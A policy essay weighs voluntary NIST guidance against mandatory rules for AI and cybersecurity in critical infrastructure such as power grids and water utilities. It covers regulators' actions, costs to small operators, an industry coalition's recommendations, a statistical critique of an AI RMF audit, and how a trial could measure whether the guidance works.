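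Regulators' current work on AI in the electricity sector is mostly about how much power AI uses. On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for "computational loads", such as data centres, by the end of the year. According to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026), these facilities can change their demand almost instantly, which can destabilise the grid. The proposed thresholds are a load of at least 50 megawatts and a connection of at least 100 kilovolts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The proposal treats a data centre as a very large customer and does not cover AI models that help grid operators decide which line to switch off.

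Water systems face weaker rules. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to computers and automated systems, and to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have. The town's utility therefore has to include B in its next assessment, but the act does not require it to follow NIST's guidance or meet a particular security standard. The EPA tried to require more in 2023 but rescinded its order after Republican-led states and industry groups sued, according to a New York Times article quoted in SEJ's *Hacks on U.S. Water Supply Follow Years of Warnings and Neglect* (2026). Jones reported in August 2026, in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, that support for stricter oversight and more funding had grown after that year's attacks on water systems.

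Congress could also set conditions on federal money. Two Republican committee chairmen have proposed banning Chinese-developed AI models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stopping operators from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the American company Anysphere built its main coding model on one from China's Moonshot AI. A utility could therefore break such a rule unknowingly if its vendor didn't disclose the base model.

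In Europe, the AI Act imposes direct legal duties. It classes AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and its preamble cites systems that monitor water pressure as an example. A might qualify, although the preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, document their data and monitor their products after sale. Under the act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Vendors selling in Europe should check the current text before relying on either date.

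### The case for voluntary guidance

Supporters of voluntary guidance usually argue that technology changes faster than legislatures can amend laws. A 2020 law listing required defences for AI would not have mentioned prompt injection. But voluntary guidance can be slow too. NIST missed both target dates for its first drafts of the AI control overlays. Meanwhile, 37% of organisations in the SANS Institute's survey on AI threats had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production or process control in OT, according to Help Net Security. A binding deadline can speed up the work. NERC submitted its data-centre proposal about four months after FERC's order, although it had been studying large loads since 2024. A law can also keep up with changing guidance without an amendment, as Montana's does by referring to the "latest version" of the AI RMF.

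Another argument is that sectors differ too much for common rules, since no single limit on error suits both a water forecast and a voltage setting. This is a good argument against one detailed rulebook, but sector regulators can write separate rules, as NERC and FERC do. Some weaknesses, such as a default password on a programmable logic controller (PLC), are also much the same at a dam, a railway or a pump station.

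Supporters also argue that operators know their own plants best. John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd that some old systems cannot be isolated from the network without serious operational problems. He thinks many standards fall short because their writers do not understand such equipment. A rule meant to prevent outages could cause one if an inspector demanded immediate isolation.

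However, managers can misjudge their own plants. In another SANS survey, every industrial security chief who answered expected operations to continue through a complete compromise of the office network, and 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. The staff who would do the manual work were much less confident. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) adds that only 14% of the leaders reported routine technical testing. SANS warns that its sample of leaders was small. Knowing a pump well also does not help an engineer judge an AI model that a vendor trained elsewhere.

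The last common argument is that rigid rules reward paperwork. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) supports this concern, noting that regulators lack practical ways to check compliance with AI security standards and that data poisoning does not fit existing audit procedures. If a law required the utility to "prevent data poisoning", an inspector might have little to examine except the utility's written claim of compliance.

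Voluntary frameworks also produce paperwork. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) observes that an organisation can fully follow the AI RMF and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a power grid. The better remedy is to require observable results. An inspector could ask an operator to disconnect B and return all 12 stations to the fixed timetable within ten minutes, and a utility with a broken switch would fail even if its policy was excellent.

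A utility that looks only at its own budget would not buy some safeguards that would benefit its town as a whole. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a bad schedule drains a water tank, which would cost the utility $200,000 and the town's households and businesses $3 million. A safeguard that costs $10,000 a year would halve that chance. On average, it would save the utility only $2,000 a year, but it would save the utility, households and businesses a combined $32,000. A town council that owns the utility may consider residents' losses too, but it also has to justify higher water bills.

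The case for mandatory rules is therefore strongest for a short list of basic, testable requirements, such as no default passwords, no PLCs on the open internet and a working manual fallback. It is weaker for AI-specific methods such as detecting poisoned data, because nobody yet knows how to test them reliably at a small plant.

### What small operators can afford

Even a short list of security measures costs money to implement. Philip Stupak, a former assistant national cyber director, said small water utilities typically have one to three technical employees who cover several roles and rely heavily on contractors, according to MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026). ITIF's *Improving State and Local Government Cybersecurity* (2026) describes underfunded IT departments and a chronic shortage of cybersecurity staff in state and local government.

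If the town's one computer specialist spent four hours on each of the 106 CSF outcomes and each of the 72 in the AI RMF, the first review would take 712 hours, or almost 18 working weeks, not including any fixes. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* counts 152,000 public water systems in the United States, so spending even $10,000 on each would cost about $1.5 billion nationwide.

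Free help can reduce this burden. The American Water Works Association's assessment tool gives a utility a customised, prioritised list of controls. In Texas, water utilities in Project Watershed 250 can get assessments, help with repairs and defensive tools at no cost. A specialist with two days a month to spare would get more from either than from reading the whole CSF.

Legislators could also place more of the duty on vendors. If A's vendor has 200 customers and each needs two days to test an update, together they spend 400 days testing the same update. The vendor could do most of the testing once, and each utility would then check only what differs at its own plant. Customers would still pay for this through higher prices, but they would not each need to employ someone who understands machine learning.

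### The OT Cyber Coalition's recommendations

The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition released its report on AI and infrastructure on November 17, 2026. Companies that sell OT security products, including Claroty, Honeywell and Nozomi Networks, founded the coalition in 2022. Its members could therefore profit if operators had to buy more security.

The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure sectors, government and the cybersecurity community. It makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the Administration on stronger basic cybersecurity, AI-enabled defences for operational technology (OT), and resilience during disruptions. The coalition wants stronger secure-by-design requirements for manufacturers to build security into their products, protections for equipment that operators cannot patch,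 and more money for operators with few resources.

The coalition's members have the most direct commercial interest in AI-enabled defences. A poor utility may benefit more from replacing its default passwords and buying float switches than from another detector. But the coalition also asks for secure products and funding, which would address a small operator's two main difficulties. The members' commercial interest is a reason to check each of the 18 proposals separately rather than dismiss them all.

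In October, the coalition had asked CISA for a binding operational directive on OT, which federal civilian agencies would have to follow. Greig reports that CISA has issued several such directives after voluntary measures proved ineffective. The proposed directive would require each agency to name an official responsible for OT, list its equipment, divide its networks and verify its backups. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo complained that the directive would not require agencies to fix the weaknesses they found, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*.

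The directive would not bind private or local operators. Supporters hope it would still influence them through federal purchasing, because a manufacturer that has to improve a controller for the government may sell the improved version to a water utility.

The coalition's main evidence for a directive also shows the limits of mandatory rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in September 2026 that only seven of 22 civilian agencies had fully met a White House requirement to inventory their connected OT and similar devices, two years after the inventories were due. The coalition's executive director, Tatyana Bolton, concluded that "guidance alone" had not closed the gap, but the inventories were already mandatory. A directive would need enforcement and funding to get better compliance.

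### An audit of the AI RMF's text

The arguments for both voluntary and mandatory use assume that following the guidance makes an operator safer. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few attempts to test the AI RMF quantitatively. Five researchers read the framework line by line, along with the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI (ALTAI) and a British toolkit on AI and data protection. They recorded a "security concern" wherever following the text as written could weaken security. Four industry experts then reviewed some of the concerns.

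The researchers scored each concern by multiplying its probability, from 1 to 5, by its severity, from 1 to 4. They found 78 concerns in the AI RMF, with an average score of 10.54 out of 20. The most common type, with 32 cases, was a process without enough instructions. Another 20 involved vague terms, such as "acceptable limits" with no definition.

One study's best-known result is that the AI RMF leaves 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed. "Unaddressed" is misleading, because the figure is the share of concerns rated high or extremely high. If the AI RMF calls for "regular tracking" without giving a frequency, the missing frequency can count as an unaddressed risk even for a utility that does the tracking every day.

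The published percentages also do not match the counts in the paper's text.

| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |
| British toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |

The paper's own counts for the three documents are almost equal, so the large differences between them disappear. Madhavan and colleagues kept the same headline figures in their July 2025 revision.

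Two other measures have similar problems. The "root cause" score is the average of each type of concern's share of the total risk. Because the shares always add up to 1, the average depends only on the number of types, not on how serious the concerns are. It is 1/4 for any document with four types of concern and 1/3 for any document with three, which matches the published scores of 0.25 for the AI RMF and the British toolkit and 0.33 for ALTAI.

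The "attack vector" index mainly measures how concentrated a document's concerns are in a few types. A document with one trivial concern would get the maximum score of 1, while one with hundreds of serious concerns spread evenly over four types would get 0.25. ALTAI's high score of 0.51 therefore does not show that its users are more exposed to attack.

Counting gaps would be weak evidence even with better formulas, because a long document has more sentences to criticise than a short one. The researchers also examined each document in isolation, although the AI RMF refers readers to other NIST publications for security details. Several of their real-world examples, such as the 2015 data breach at the insurer Anthem, happened years before NIST published the framework. The audit supports the narrower claim that much of the AI RMF is vague, but it doesn't compare organisations that followed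 the framework with those that didn't.

### Evidence from incidents and federal reviews

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) compared 480 AI incidents with the AI RMF, the EU AI Act and the EU's data protection law. In 48.8% of the incidents, the organisation's conduct was highly consistent with the AI RMF, largely because organisations took systems out of use. The study concludes that this often reflects repairs after the event rather than continuous risk management. In 77.1% of incidents, it found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires after a product goes on sale.

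These figures show how organisations behave after an incident, but not how many incidents good preventive measures stopped. To measure that, the researchers would also have needed to study organisations that had no incident. Companies seldom publish their logs, so a lack of evidence of monitoring does not prove that nobody was monitoring.

Federal agencies have not produced a reliable baseline of AI risk in critical infrastructure. An October 2023 executive order required the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess AI risks in their sectors. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reviewed the 17 resulting assessments, which covered 16 sectors and one subsector. All of them identified uses of AI, but none measured both how much harm an event could cause and how likely it was. Without both measurements, no agency could fully match its safeguards to the risks.

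The agencies had only 90 days for the work, and the guidance from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not cover everything they needed. DHS improved its template in August 2024, but GAO still found gaps and recommended another update in December 2024. As of February 2026, DHS had not completed that update. It said the work had been paused because of a wider review of infrastructure policy, and estimated that it would finish by March 31, 2027. The White House rescinded the executive order that required the assessments in January 2025.

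Information about operators' use of ordinary cybersecurity guidance is also incomplete. A separate GAO report lists an earlier recommendation that DHS determine how far key infrastructure sectors have adopted leading cybersecurity practices. Without knowing which operators follow the CSF, and how thoroughly, nobody can measure its effect on the sector as a whole.

### What surveys can and cannot measure

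In a Takepoint Research survey, 87.7% of respondents were using, testing, considering or planning AI for OT cybersecurity. Just over a third had controls to protect AI tools from manipulation or supply-chain attacks, but only 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them, according to Nozomi Networks, which co-sponsored the survey. Respondents did not have to show that their controls worked, and the survey did not measure whether those controls came from NIST.

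The SANS survey of industrial security found that 34% of organisations had an incident in the past year, up from 22% the year before. The share of respondents reporting an incident that affected safety rose from 8% to 13%, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These increases came after NIST published its OT guide and CSF 2.0, but they do not show that the guidance failed, because attackers may have become more active or the affected operators may not have followed it.

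The survey also linked yearly recovery tests to faster recovery, but it relied on respondents' own estimates, so it cannot show how much downtime the tests prevented.

To judge whether the guidance works, we would need to compare actual harm at similar operators that do and do not follow it. None of the results described here makes that comparison for the AI RMF, the Cyber AI Profile or the overlays. The profile is still a draft and the overlays are unfinished, so no one has been able to measure the effects of their final versions.

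A fair trial would be possible, but a large one would be necessary to detect an effect on rare disasters. Suppose a state offered free help with NIST's guidance to randomly chosen water utilities and compared them with others that had to wait a year. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of utilities in each group would be roughly:

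n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the proportion of utilities that have the problem without help, and p₂ is the proportion that have it with help. If help reduced the share of utilities with a serious incident each year from 2% to 1%, the trial would need about 2,300 utilities in each group. If the trial instead measured how many utilities had a PLC on the open internet, and help reduced this from 20% to 10%, about 200 in each group would be enough. A state could also count exposed PLCs with a scan, without waiting for an attack or relying on utilities' own reports.
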